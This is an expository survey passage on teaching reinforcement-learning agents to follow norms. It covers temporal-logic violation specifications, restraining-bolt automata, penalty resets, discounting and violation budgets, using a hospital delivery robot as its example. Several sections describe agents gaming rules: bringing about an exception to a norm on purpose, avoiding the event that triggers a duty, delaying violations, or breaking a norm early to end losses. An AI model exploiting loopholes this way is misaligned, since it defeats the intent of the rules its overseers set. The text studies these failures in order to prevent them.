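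| Rule for the robot | Kind | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| After collecting medicine, deliver it before the alarm | Achievement | ◇(collect ∧ (¬deliver U alarm)) |
| After collecting medicine, keep it cold until delivery | Maintenance | ◇(collect ∧ (¬deliver U ¬cold)) |
| After entering the ward, clean the wheels before entering the kitchen | Achievement | ◇(ward ∧ (¬clean U kitchen)) |

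The formulas specify details that are ambiguous in the English. If the robot delivers the medicine at the same step as the alarm sounds, it is too late, because "deliver" was false at every earlier step. If the run ends before the alarm, there is no violation, even if the robot never delivered anything. The timing of the penalty also differs, since the robot breaks the maintenance obligation at the step when it lets the medicine get warm, but if it sets off in the wrong direction, it breaks the achievement obligation only when the alarm sounds.

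A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent violates another norm. If the hospital bans the robot from the ward, the duty to clean its wheels becomes a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after the robot has broken the ban. If a designer joins the two rules into one formula with "and", the second rule makes no difference once the robot has entered the ward, because the formula is then false whether or not the robot cleans its wheels. Neufeld and colleagues therefore give each norm its own violation specification and penalty, so that a robot in the ward can still avoid the second penalty by cleaning its wheels.

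One test used a grid game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market and bandits attack it in dangerous areas. One norm required the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5. The other required it to give up its goods if bandits attacked it there, with a penalty of 120. The game forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, though it could have gathered more resources there.

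### From a formula to an enlarged state

The construction has four steps:

1. The designer writes a violation specification for each norm.
2. A program translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a small machine with a start state, one or more final states, and a table that determines the next state from the current state and the labels at this step. It reaches a final state exactly when the formula becomes true.
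3. The designer pairs the environment state s with the current states q₁, …, q_N of all N automata. This combination is called the product.
4. The agent runs Q-learning on the enlarged state (s, q₁, …, q_N) and loses penalty rᵢ whenever automaton i reaches a final state.

For the duty to deliver medicine before the alarm, three norm states are enough:

| Norm state | Labels at this step | Next norm state |
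|---|---|---|
| Idle | "collect", without "deliver" or "alarm" | Open |
| Idle | "collect" and "alarm" | Violated |
| Open | "deliver", without "alarm" | Idle |
| Open | "alarm" | Violated |
| Idle or open | Anything else | Unchanged |

"Idle" covers both a robot that has not collected medicine and a robot that has delivered it, because neither has anything left to do. With one norm, the Q-learning update becomes:

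Q((s, q), a) ← Q((s, q), a) + α [ R − r·v + γ max Q((s′, q′), a′) − Q((s, q), a) ]

Here α is again the learning rate, v again marks a violation with a 1, and q′ is the norm state after this step.

Suppose the robot has collected medicine and is at a junction, also carrying a parcel worth 10. The alarm will sound in three steps, and the robot's state includes the time. The robot can deliver the parcel first, which takes two steps, or deliver the medicine first and then the parcel, which takes five. The medicine earns no reward, the penalty is 4, and the run continues until the parcel has arrived and the alarm has sounded.

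| Step | Parcel first | Norm state after the step | Reward | Medicine first | Norm state after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive | Open | 0 | Drive | Open | 0 |
| 2 | Deliver parcel | Open | 10 | Deliver medicine | Idle | 0 |
| 3 | Alarm | Violated | −4 | Alarm | Idle | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | Drive | Idle | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | Deliver parcel | Idle | 10 |

Delivering the parcel first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 4 = 5.76, and delivering the medicine first is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, so the robot delivers the medicine first. If the norm state is "idle" at the same junction and time, the values are 9 and 6.561, so the robot delivers the parcel first. The penalty lowers only the entries whose norm state is "open", so the duty doesn't affect trips without medicine.

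The delay before the alarm also weakens the penalty. An immediate penalty would only have to exceed 2.439, as with the ward ban, but this one comes two steps later, so it has to exceed 2.439 / 0.81 ≈ 3.01. A designer who ignores discounting can easily set the penalty too low when the deadline is distant. The robot could also abandon the medicine without a penalty if the run ended as soon as the parcel arrived, before the alarm sounded.

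Neufeld and colleagues show that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one with history-dependent penalties, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. They also let the automaton take the agent's actions as labels, since many norms forbid an action regardless of the state it leads to. The equivalence assumes correct labels, and the effects of a labelling error last longer than with simpler norms. If the robot's software fails to detect the collection, the norm state stays "idle" for the whole trip and the duty never begins.

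A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. The medicine automaton becomes one when the designer attaches a reward of −4 to its transitions into "violated".

### How fast the state grows

The enlarged problem has |S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N states, where |S| is the number of environment states and nᵢ is the number of states in automaton i. With 100 places and ten norms, each tracked by a three-state automaton, that is 100 × 3¹⁰ = 5,904,900 states. With 4 actions, the table needs about 23.6 million entries, compared with 400 for the places alone.

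The agent may never meet most of these combinations. If each automaton leaves "violated" at once so that it can register further violations, it can only be "idle" or "open" between steps, so there are at most 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states. A norm such as the plain ward ban then needs no memory. Neufeld and colleagues also point out that an automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of its formula in the worst case, but that it depends mainly on the number of temporal operators in the formula and how deeply they are nested. Most norms need few such operators, so the number of norms is usually the greater problem.

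A deep network can take the norm states as extra inputs, which avoids multiplying the size of a value table. Each automaton state has one input, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Ten automata with three states each add only 30 inputs. The network can then estimate values for combinations of open duties that rarely occurred in training, but these estimates carry the same risk of error as those for new combinations of bans.

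These inputs record how far each norm has progressed but not its content. Abate and colleagues note that standard translations give automaton states arbitrary numbers with no logical structure. State 1 may mean "deliver the medicine" in one automaton and "stay out of the kitchen" in another, so what a network learns from one doesn't transfer to the other.

### Why restraining bolts punish violations

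The original restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards an agent when a formula is true. A designer could use it for norms by rewarding a compliance specification such as □(β → α), but this recreates the problem of the robot that waits at the depot to collect its bonus. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the automaton for such a formula stays in a final state as long as the trigger β has not occurred, so the agent can collect reward while it waits.

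They work through a case in which no reward produces the right behaviour. A merchant stands in a dangerous area on a path with a rock and a tree. It earns 50 for gathering a resource and 100 for each resource it brings to market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives r at every step at which the compliance formula allows it. They compare three plans:

- Obey the norm, gather ore and sell it: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, plus r at each of ten steps.
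- Gather both ore and wood and sell them: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, plus r at nine of the ten steps.
- Stay in the dangerous area and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape: r at each of 15 steps, followed by a loss of 50.

With γ = 0.9, obeying is better than cutting wood only if r is above 103.14. It is better than staying in the dangerous area only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r satisfies both conditions.

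If the designer instead subtracts r for cutting wood, the merchant still leaves the tree alone only if r > 103.14. But staying in the dangerous area now earns nothing and ends in a loss, so obeying is better at any r. Any penalty above 103.14 therefore works, with no upper limit.

One could also keep the reward and change the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, any r between about 76.2 and 123.3 would work. But this makes the agent give less weight to all future rewards, and Neufeld and colleagues object that someone may already have tuned γ for the main task.

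Penalties don't remove every reason to stall. In a later experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, every path to the market led through a dangerous area. A merchant whose only norm was to avoid such areas circled near its home until time ran out. It gained nothing by circling, but every other plan would have left it worse off. When the merchant also had a more important duty to reach the market before sunset, it went through the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

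These tests are demonstrations on small maps, and in the earlier paper the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. In one test, a penalty of 50 for not reaching the market before sunset led the merchant to take a shorter, less profitable route. The tests show that the construction can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often it would do so in larger settings.

### Norm avoidance

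A conditional duty gives the agent a reason to prevent the event that triggers it. At the junction, the robot's position has a value of 9 without medicine and 6.561 with it. A robot that can choose whether to collect medicine will therefore leave it at the pharmacy, without breaking any norm. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. If the robot stays out of the ward to avoid a cleaning, nobody is worse off. But if patients need the medicine, the hospital has to add a duty to collect it.

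*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses *norm avoidance* mainly for a related problem, in which the agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm. The thesis calls a norm "defeated" when an exception makes it inapplicable. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds to make up the time without technically breaking a rule.

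The hospital robot could do the same. Suppose it may enter the ward only with an urgent parcel, and a parcel becomes urgent after one step at the depot. Waiting and then driving through the ward is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 6.561 for the detour. The robot gains by waiting whenever the wait is shorter than three steps. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, since the exception for urgent parcels cancels it.

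In two situations, the thesis excuses an agent for doing what a defeated norm forbids. In the first, something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant path to the goal exists. For example, a robot whose parcel was urgent from the start may use the ward if there is no other way to deliver it. In the second, the agent defeated the norm while on a fully compliant path to some goal and couldn't have reached that goal otherwise.

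To apply this idea, the agent learns additional Q-functions. One predicts whether a norm will be defeated. The agent counts as responsible for a defeat if it takes an action that makes the defeat more likely than another available action would. A second function predicts whether the agent will do something a norm forbids after defeating that norm itself. The agent has to remember its responsibility for the rest of the run, which adds to the history it must track.

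These functions carry forward the worst value along a path instead of adding the values up. The signal that a norm is defeated repeats at every step, so a sum would grow with the length of the path, and the agent would seem responsible for a defeat merely because it took a longer route.

The simplest version of the remedy, called Lex, chooses actions by applying three criteria in strict order. It first minimises violations, then minimises acts forbidden by norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward. For the robot at the depot, waiting and taking the detour both cause no violations. But waiting makes the robot responsible for the exception it uses in the ward, so it takes the detour.

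Two extended versions also use a function that predicts which goals the agent will reach. Lex-C prefers the most compliant path to a goal. Lex-O also forgives an agent that defeated a norm on the way to another legitimate goal. The thesis compared them on six small cases:

| Method | Cases with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | 5 of 6 |
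| Lex-O | 6 of 6 |

Lex failed, for example, when an obstacle blocked a car's road, because it used the resulting permission to drive on the pavement although a longer legal route existed. The only case that separates Lex-C from Lex-O is open to dispute, and the thesis suggests Lex-C for readers who disagree with its judgment there. All six cases are deterministic and were built to match the thesis's own definition, so they test whether the methods implement that definition, not whether they would detect avoidance in an unfamiliar setting. The extended versions also need someone to label the goals. A robot that leaves the medicine at the pharmacy defeats no norm, so none of the additional functions for defeated norms would register this.

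### Rewriting the formula as events occur

An automaton in the product belongs to one formula, so a new norm requires a new automaton and more training. An agent can instead take the formula itself as input. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, trained agents on instructions in linear temporal logic and updated the instruction after every step by a procedure called progression. Progression replaces a formula with whatever remains to be done after the latest labels. The rule for "until" is:

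prog(σ, p U q) = prog(σ, q) ∨ (prog(σ, p) ∧ (p U q))

Here σ is the set of labels at this step and ∨ means "or". For a basic fact, prog gives "true" if the fact is among the labels and "false" if it is not. A robot that has collected medicine might have the instruction ¬alarm U deliver, which means that it must deliver the medicine and the alarm must not sound before then. Progression gives the following results:

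| Labels at this step | Remaining formula | Equivalent norm state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "deliver" nor "alarm" | ¬alarm U deliver | Open |
| "deliver" | true | Fulfilled |
| "alarm" only | false | Violated |

If n is the remaining formula, the Q-function Q(s, a; n) needs no separate norm state, because n contains both the content of the rule and its current state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that takes only the current state and the remaining formula as input can do as well as one that takes the whole history. Their agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning a Q-function to choose them, but the proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

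They encoded formulas with a graph neural network, which processes a formula as a tree of operators, or with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes it as a sequence of symbols. The agents moved around a 7 × 7 grid of letters and had to reach some letters while avoiding others. The set of possible tasks had over 970 million members, so most test tasks were new. Agents earned 1 for completing a task and −1 for breaking it, with these average totals:

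| Agent | Tasks like those in training | Longer sequences | More parallel parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression, graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Progression, GRU | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| No progression, GRU with memory of past steps | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Sees only which letters help or harm next | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The two GRU agents give the clearest evidence that an explicit record of progress helps. The agent that received the updated formula scored 0.89, while the agent without progression scored 0.32, even though it could in principle have learned to track its own progress. The graph network handled sequences up to twice as deep as those in training, but it did much worse when a task had three parallel parts instead of two. More simultaneous duties may therefore be harder to handle than longer sequences.

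The new tasks recombined letters seen in training, and Vaezipoor and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with unseen letters. A robot trained this way might handle a new rule about the ward, the kitchen and the alarm, but that ability would not necessarily extend to a rule about a room it has no label for.

Progression also works poorly for standing prohibitions. The formula □¬ward can become false but can never become true while the run continues, so a task that includes it never earns the reward of 1. The designer has to give the ban an end point, as in ¬ward U parcel, which means "stay out of the ward until you have delivered the parcel".

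### Choosing a path through the automaton

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles instructions without an end point, such as visiting two places again and again. Its agent uses a Büchi automaton instead of rewriting the formula, and updates the automaton's current state as events occur. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run that visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The program finds every path from the current automaton state that leads to an accepting state and back to a state already on the path. It turns each path into a list of what to reach and what to avoid at each stage. The network receives such a list instead of the automaton state's number. For the open medicine duty, the list would have one stage: reach "deliver" and avoid "alarm". During training, the agent practises random lists and learns a value function V(s, σ) for state s and list σ. When it receives a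 formula, it picks the list with the highest value and follows it until the automaton changes state.

This value function is norm-conditioned in the sense used here, except that it applies to tasks rather than norms. The agent uses it to choose between ways of satisfying a formula. For instance, if the robot may deliver to either of two rooms but must stay out of the ward, it can choose the room whose route is less likely to take it into the ward.

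Jackermeier and Abate compared the methods on 16 complex tasks in three simulated environments, with 15 million training steps for each method. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, and averaged about 96% over the 16 tasks. LTL2Action succeeded in 7% to 100% and averaged about 61%. DeepLTL also usually finished in fewer steps. In one letter task it took 9.7 steps on average, while LTL2Action took 29.5. LTL2Action's results varied widely between training runs, so its averages are less certain.

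DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its accepting paths before it can act, which requires too much computation for complicated formulas. Abate and colleagues instead use a translation that labels each automaton state with formulas describing what remains to be done. The program builds a state only when the agent reaches it, and the network takes the state's formulas as input. Two states that both require the robot to visit the pharmacy next can then have similar encodings even if they belong to different instructions. Abate and colleagues report that the method succeeds on specifications too complex for earlier methods.

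### Instructions and norms

An instruction of this kind differs from a norm in what happens after a failure. In LTL2Action, the episode ends with a reward of −1 as soon as the formula becomes false. DeepLTL's training episodes also end with −1 when the agent meets something it should avoid. Suppose the robot has the instruction ¬ward U parcel and a crowd pushes it into the ward. The formula becomes false and the episode ends, so the robot never learns to leave quickly, clean its wheels or deliver the parcel anyway.

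A norm has to keep guiding the agent after a violation. In the product construction, the robot incurs the penalty for entering the ward and then has a duty to clean its wheels, and the parcel is still worth 10. The penalty can also be larger for a serious breach than for a minor one, whereas a single false formula gives a reward of −1 however serious the breach. A designer could combine the approaches by giving the network a separate remaining formula for each norm, subtracting that norm's penalty when the agent breaks it, and letting the run continue. The results for LTL2Action and DeepLTL suggest that a network can learn from such inputs, but those agents never had to act under a norm they had already broken.

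## Counting violations that last or recur

A norm can keep guiding an agent after a violation only if the agent loses something by continuing or repeating it. How much the agent loses depends on what the designer counts as one violation.

### Three charging rules

Suppose the robot has two errands in the ward. Each takes one step, and five steps lie between them. The ward ban is in force throughout and the penalty is 1. The robot can stay inside for all seven steps, or it can leave after the first errand and come back for the second. Without discounting, the plans cost:

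| Charging rule | Stay inside | Leave and return |
|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Once per occurrence | 1 | 2 |
| Once per step | 7 | 2 |

An episode is one run of the robot from start to finish. If the robot is penalized only once per episode, the penalty applies when it first enters the ward, and nothing it does afterwards changes the total. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage it from remaining in the ward after the first errand or from returning later in the run, and if leaving takes any time or effort, the robot stays.

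An occurrence is an unbroken stretch of violation. When each occurrence carries a penalty of 1, the robot avoids a second penalty by staying in the ward between the errands, so this rule encourages one long violation over two short ones. Under a per-step penalty, the robot leaves between the errands, because staying would add five penalized steps and a second entry adds no penalty of its own.

The right rule depends on the harm the norm is meant to prevent. If the robot's motor disturbs the patients, the harm grows with every step, and if the door wakes them, it grows with every entry. If the robot carries an infection into a sterile ward, the first entry may do nearly all the damage. A designer can also penalize both entries and steps. With a penalty of e per entry and r per step, the total is e + 7r for staying and 2e + 2r for leaving, so the robot leaves if e is less than 5r.

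The rules also differ in what the agent's state must include. If the penalty applies once per episode, the state must show whether it has already been applied. If it applies once per occurrence, the state must show whether the violation had already begun at the previous step, which can be determined from the robot's position.

### How restraining bolts reset

The violation specifications in the previous section begin with ◇, and such a formula stays true once it becomes true. Its automaton therefore stays in its final state for the rest of the run. Restraining bolts subtract the penalty at every step that ends with the automaton in a final state, so a robot that entered the ward once would lose 1 at every later step, inside or outside. Under either plan, it would have lost 7 by the end of the second errand. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld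 and colleagues point out that their merchant would then have no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, because it would incur the penalty either way.

They solve this by resetting the automaton after each violation. The reset depends on the kind of norm. A punctual obligation, such as the ward ban, applies at each step separately and has no deadline.

| Kind of norm | Example | State after a violation | What the agent pays for |
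|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Stay out of the ward | Initial state | Every step in the ward |
| Achievement | Deliver the medicine before the alarm | Initial state | Each missed deadline, once |
| Maintenance | Keep the medicine cold until delivery | Previous state | Every warm step until delivery |

The maintenance obligation needs a different reset because it is still in force after the violation. Suppose the medicine is warm at steps 3, 4 and 5 and reaches the patient at step 8. If the automaton returned to its initial state, "idle", after step 3, it would wait for a new collection and miss the violations at steps 4 and 5. It instead returns to "open", its state before the violation, and counts all three.

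The count also depends on how the designer defines the labels. If the label is "in the ward", the reset for punctual obligations produces a penalty at every step. If the label is true only at the moment of entry, the same automaton produces one penalty per occurrence.

If the automaton returns to its previous state after a violation, it can lose track of an event that happened at the same step. If the robot collects medicine that is already warm, the automaton registers a violation and goes back to "idle", so the duty never opens and later steps with warm medicine carry no penalty. If the robot hands over warm medicine, the automaton goes back to "open" and does not record the delivery. A designer can write the transitions for these two cases by hand.

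In a 2026 experiment, agents usually kept to a norm after breaking it. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with these resets to play Pac-Man, a maze game where the player can sometimes eat the ghosts chasing it. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and a more important one required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, so the agent had to break one of them. Agents trained with PPO missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. They ate more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games, while PPO agents without norms averaged 3.64 ghosts. The researchers did not train agents without resets, so how much the resets contributed is unknown.

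### Duties that outlast their violation

In legal logic, an obligation is perdurant if it stays in force after a violation, as an unpaid bill is still due after its due date. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) divides achievement obligations into perdurant and non-perdurant ones. According to *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), missing the deadline of a perdurant obligation is a violation, usually with a penalty, and the original duty remains. These distinctions can be hard to express in existing logics. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn found shortcomings in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects over time, and extended it to cover the different types of obligation.

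The reset for achievement obligations treats them all as non-perdurant. Suppose the alarm has just sounded and the robot is at the junction with both the medicine and a parcel worth 10. It can deliver them in either order, the first at step 2 and the second at step 5. The automaton has returned to "idle", so delivering the parcel first again has a value of 9, and delivering the medicine first has a value of 6.561. The robot delivers the parcel and never brings the medicine, because it gains nothing from a late delivery.

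To make the duty perdurant, the designer can add a norm state called "overdue", which the automaton enters when the alarm sounds and leaves when the robot delivers the medicine. The robot then loses r at each step that ends with the medicine still overdue:

- Medicine first: 6.561 − r
- Parcel first, then medicine: 9 − r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 9 − 3.439r

The robot brings the medicine first if r is greater than 1. As before, the run has to continue after the parcel arrives.

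Legal accounts don't settle how many violations to count. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives each obligation one verdict, satisfied or violated, for each interval in which it is in force. Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) treats a maintenance obligation as violated if its content fails at any instant of that interval. By either definition, seven steps in the ward under a single ban count as one violation, and so do two separate visits. This is enough for an auditor checking whether someone complied, but a learning agent that is already in violation also needs to know whether its next step will make things worse.

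The same literature allows violations to be compensated for. According to *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, a violation followed by the required compensation can still be legal, though less ideal than compliance. The duty to compensate may itself be violated, and that violation may also be compensated for, so *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* defines compensation recursively.

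Restraining bolts do not cancel the penalty for a violation when the robot compensates for it. A robot that cleans its wheels after entering the ward is still penalized for having entered. A designer could return the penalty r when the robot finishes cleaning. If that happens two steps after entry and γ = 0.9, the returned amount is worth 0.81r at the moment of entry. The robot still loses 0.19r, so compliance remains slightly better, and the loss grows if the robot delays cleaning.

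### Duration and delay under discounting

Discounting changes the cost of a long violation. If the robot violates a norm for k steps, starting now, and loses r at each step, the cost is

C = r + γr + γ²r + … + γᵏ⁻¹r

Multiplying by γ and subtracting the result from C cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves C − γC = r − γᵏr. Therefore

C = r(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives:

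| Violating steps | Undiscounted cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.217 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.513 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.784 |
| Endless | Infinite | 10 |

The penalty for ten steps of violation is already about two thirds of the penalty for an endless one. The robot still has a reason to stop after ten steps, because the penalty for continuing forever, calculated from that point, is again 10. But at the outset, the robot would accept an endless violation in exchange for any immediate benefit worth more than 10.

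As with the penalty at the alarm, a later violation counts for less. A single violation 20 steps from now counts as 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 instead of 1. If the robot has to enter the ward once during its run and nothing else affects its choice, its best choice is to wait until the last possible moment.

When a reward follows the violation, waiting also delays the reward. Suppose the robot can make a delivery only by going through the ward. With a penalty of 4, entering now is worth 9 − 4 = 5 and entering one step later is worth 4.5, so the robot goes at once. With a penalty of 12, entering now is worth −3 and entering one step later is worth −2.7, so the robot keeps waiting, and in an endless run it never makes the delivery. The hospital may want this if the ban matters more than the parcel. But if the robot has to enter eventually, the patients gain nothing from the delay.

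### What the discounted-count theorem guarantees

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld and colleagues give each norm its own value function, with a reward of −1 whenever the norm's automaton reaches a final state and 0 otherwise. A policy is maximally compliant if it achieves the highest possible value for every norm from every state. They prove that any such policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. This holds because each norm's value is the negative of that count.

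A maximally compliant policy exists only if the norms don't conflict. A sufficient condition is that in every state at least one action is best for all the norms. A later section covers priorities between norms, which are needed when this condition fails.

The guarantee also concerns the discounted count, which can be lower for a policy that commits more violations. With γ = 0.9, a single violation now adds 1 to the count, while two consecutive violations starting seven steps from now add 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.909. If the robot has to choose between them, the maximally compliant policy commits the two later violations. If the pair starts six steps from now, it adds about 1.010, and the policy chooses the single violation.

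Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, tested a choice of this kind with a similar measure, the expected non-compliance count. The merchant's map had four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could enter the second, or avoid it and later have to cross the other two. It entered the second, committing one more violation instead of two. This is the better choice with or without discounting when the later areas are close enough, but on a longer map the discounted count could favour avoiding the second area.

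The expected non-compliance count is also limited because it counts steps with at least one violation, not individual violations. In a dangerous area, the merchant was already breaking one norm. Fighting the bandits broke a second, but the step still counted once, so the merchant fought. Neufeld added a tie-break that makes the agent choose, from the actions with the lowest expected count, one that breaks the fewest norms at the current step. The merchant then gave up its goods, as the second norm required. Keeping a separate count for each norm, as in the theorem, avoids the problem without a tie-break.

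### The length of a time step

Engineers usually choose the length of a step. If they replace the robot's controller with one that makes ten decisions in the time the old one made one, a visit that used to last one step becomes ten violating steps. A per-step penalty therefore has to shrink with the length of the step.

The discount factor has to change too, so that the robot discounts at the same rate per second. If each old step becomes m new ones, the settings that preserve the old values are

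γ′ = γ^(1/m) and r′ = r(1 − γ′) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, r = 1 and m = 10, these give γ′ ≈ 0.9895 and r′ ≈ 0.105. The total discounted penalty is then still 1 for a visit of one old step and 10 for an endless violation. If the engineers change the discount factor but leave the penalty per step at 1, the total for an endless violation rises to about 95, making the robot much more cautious than intended. If they change neither, that total stays at 10, but the delivery through the ward is worth only 10 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1.35 instead of 9, because the reward now arrives after 20 steps.

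A penalty per occurrence or per episode doesn't need rescaling when the controller's time step changes, because the number of entries into the ward doesn't depend on the length of the step. A designer who penalizes both entering the ward and staying there should therefore rescale only the penalty for staying.

### Totals and averages without discounting

The simplest way to remove the incentive to delay is to stop discounting violations. In a run of fixed length, the agent can minimise the total number of violations, and one at the last step then counts as much as one at the first. In an endless run, the total may be infinite for every available policy, so a robot that enters the ward once a day gets the same total as one that enters once a minute. Learning also becomes harder, because proofs that repeated updates converge often rely on a discount factor below 1 to shrink the errors.

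An agent can instead minimise the long-run average number of violations per step. This average distinguishes the two robots, but a finite number of violations doesn't affect it. A robot that spends its first thousand steps in the ward and never returns has an average of zero, the same as a robot that never enters.

As a compromise, Neufeld and colleagues trained their Pac-Man agents with discounted penalties but chose the size of those penalties by the undiscounted number of violations per game. For each norm, they measured how far the agent stayed below the largest possible number of violations. When the ban on eating ghosts was the only norm, agents trained with a deep Q-network broke it 0.0089 times per game, compared with 3.71 times for agents without norms. This method uses the violation count, which is what matters to the designer, but only after training. The agent learns from discounted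 values, so it can still favour delaying violations while it trains with a given set of penalties. The designer also has to know the largest possible number of violations, which is easy to find in a short game but may not exist for a robot that never stops running.

### Violation budgets in the state

A designer can also give the agent a budget of violations and include the remaining budget in the state. *Sauté RL* (2022) uses this method for safety costs. In a simple undiscounted version, the robot starts with a budget z, and each violating step reduces z by 1. The robot receives its ordinary reward while z is at least 0, and a large negative reward instead at every step once z falls below 0.

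With a budget of 2, the robot can complete both errands if it leaves the ward in between, but if it stays inside, it exceeds the budget at the third step. Because the Q-function takes z as an input, it can assign entering the ward one value when two violations are left and another when none are. The limit applies to each run separately, whereas a limit on the expected number of violations lets runs with few violations offset runs with many. The same Q-function can also be used for several budgets, since a new budget only changes the starting value of z.

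Violations carry no penalty until the robot exceeds the budget. With a budget of 7, the robot has no reason to leave the ward between errands, and in any run it may use up the whole budget to save a little time. Once it has exceeded the budget, further violations don't change the reward, so it again has no reason to stop. A designer can fix both problems by keeping a small penalty for each violation alongside the budget, but then has to choose the size of that penalty, as before.

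Discounting can also bring back the incentive to delay. To make the budget match a discounted cost, *Sauté RL* divides what remains by the discount factor after each step:

z′ = (z − c) / γ

Here c is the cost of the step. With γ = 0.9, an unused budget of 1 grows to about 8.2 after 20 steps, enough for 16 violating steps in a row. If the hospital wants a fixed number of violations per run, it has to set γ to 1 in this formula, even if the robot discounts its task reward.

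### Stopping reward after a violation

Another approach is to withhold all further reward once the agent has broken a norm. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, used this approach to train a simulated robot to buy batteries in a shop. The robot had to pick up the right item, pay at the cash register and leave by the door, in that order. It earned a share of 1 for each norm it fulfilled and another 1 for fulfilling all of them. The researchers withheld later rewards because, with fixed rewards for each norm, a robot could break the rule about order and still collect the rewards for the others.

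They also tried restarting the episode as soon as the robot broke a norm. This created a new loophole, because the robot lost 0.0001 at every step and could have avoided the remaining losses by breaking a norm early. To close it, they subtracted those losses when they restarted the episode. Averaged over ten training runs, restarting did slightly better than cancelling the rewards. Both methods improved on an earlier experiment in which the robot received a reward only for fulfilling every norm. In that experiment, only one of ten runs with the full set of inputs succeeded, even though the task had fewer rules about order. Even with these methods, not every run with the full inputs came close to the best behaviour within four million steps.

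These methods help an agent learn a sequence that it should never break, but teach it little about what to do after a violation. A robot that has left the shop without paying gains nothing by going back to pay. If the episode restarts after a violation, the agent can't learn a contrary-to-duty obligation at all, for the same reason as an agent trained with LTL2Action. The effective penalty also depends on how much reward is still to come. The hospital robot would lose the whole value of a delivery if it entered the ward beforehand, but would lose nothing if it entered after the last delivery of the day.

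## Norms written in ordinary language

Hospital staff state their rules in ordinary language, not in the logic a designer can use to write a violation specification. For example, if wet wheels make the ward floor slippery, a nurse might give the delivery robot the rule "Do not enter the ward after washing your wheels." A value function can take this sentence as its norm input, but the agent then needs another way to detect violations because the sentence doesn't come with an automaton.

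### From a sentence to an action value

Most methods use some version of these steps:

1. A text encoder, usually a language model, turns the sentence into an embedding e, a fixed-length list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.
2. A second encoder turns the agent's observations, or its whole history h, into another list of numbers.
3. A cost model compares the two lists and predicts a violation cost ĉ, for example 0 for no violation and 1 for a certain one.
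4. The value function takes e as an input and learns from ĉ instead of from checked violations.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes the route from text to cost as a mapping that translates each written rule into a cost function. With a penalty r, the Bellman equation becomes:

Q(s, h, a; e) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − r·ĉ(h′, e) + γ max Q(s′, h′, a′; e) ]

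Here h′ is the history including this step. Errors can enter at every stage. The sentence may be ambiguous, the encoder may give similar embeddings to rules with different meanings, the observation may leave out the washing, and the cost model may assign the wrong cost to what happened. Even with correct costs, the value function may generalise badly to a sentence it was not trained on.

Suppose the robot has washed its wheels, the penalty is 4, and the cost model misses a share m of violations at random. Q-learning averages over hits and misses, so the ward route is worth 9 − 4(1 − m) instead of 5, and the robot enters the ward once m exceeds 0.39. False alarms have the opposite effect. If the robot has not washed its wheels but the model wrongly reports a violation on more than 61% of its trips, the robot takes an unnecessary detour, as it does when it is more than 61% sure of an uncertain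 ban. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute an over-cautious policy in their tests to this kind of error.

A larger penalty can make up for a detector's random misses but not for systematic ones, such as when it never recognises the ward.

### HazardWorld

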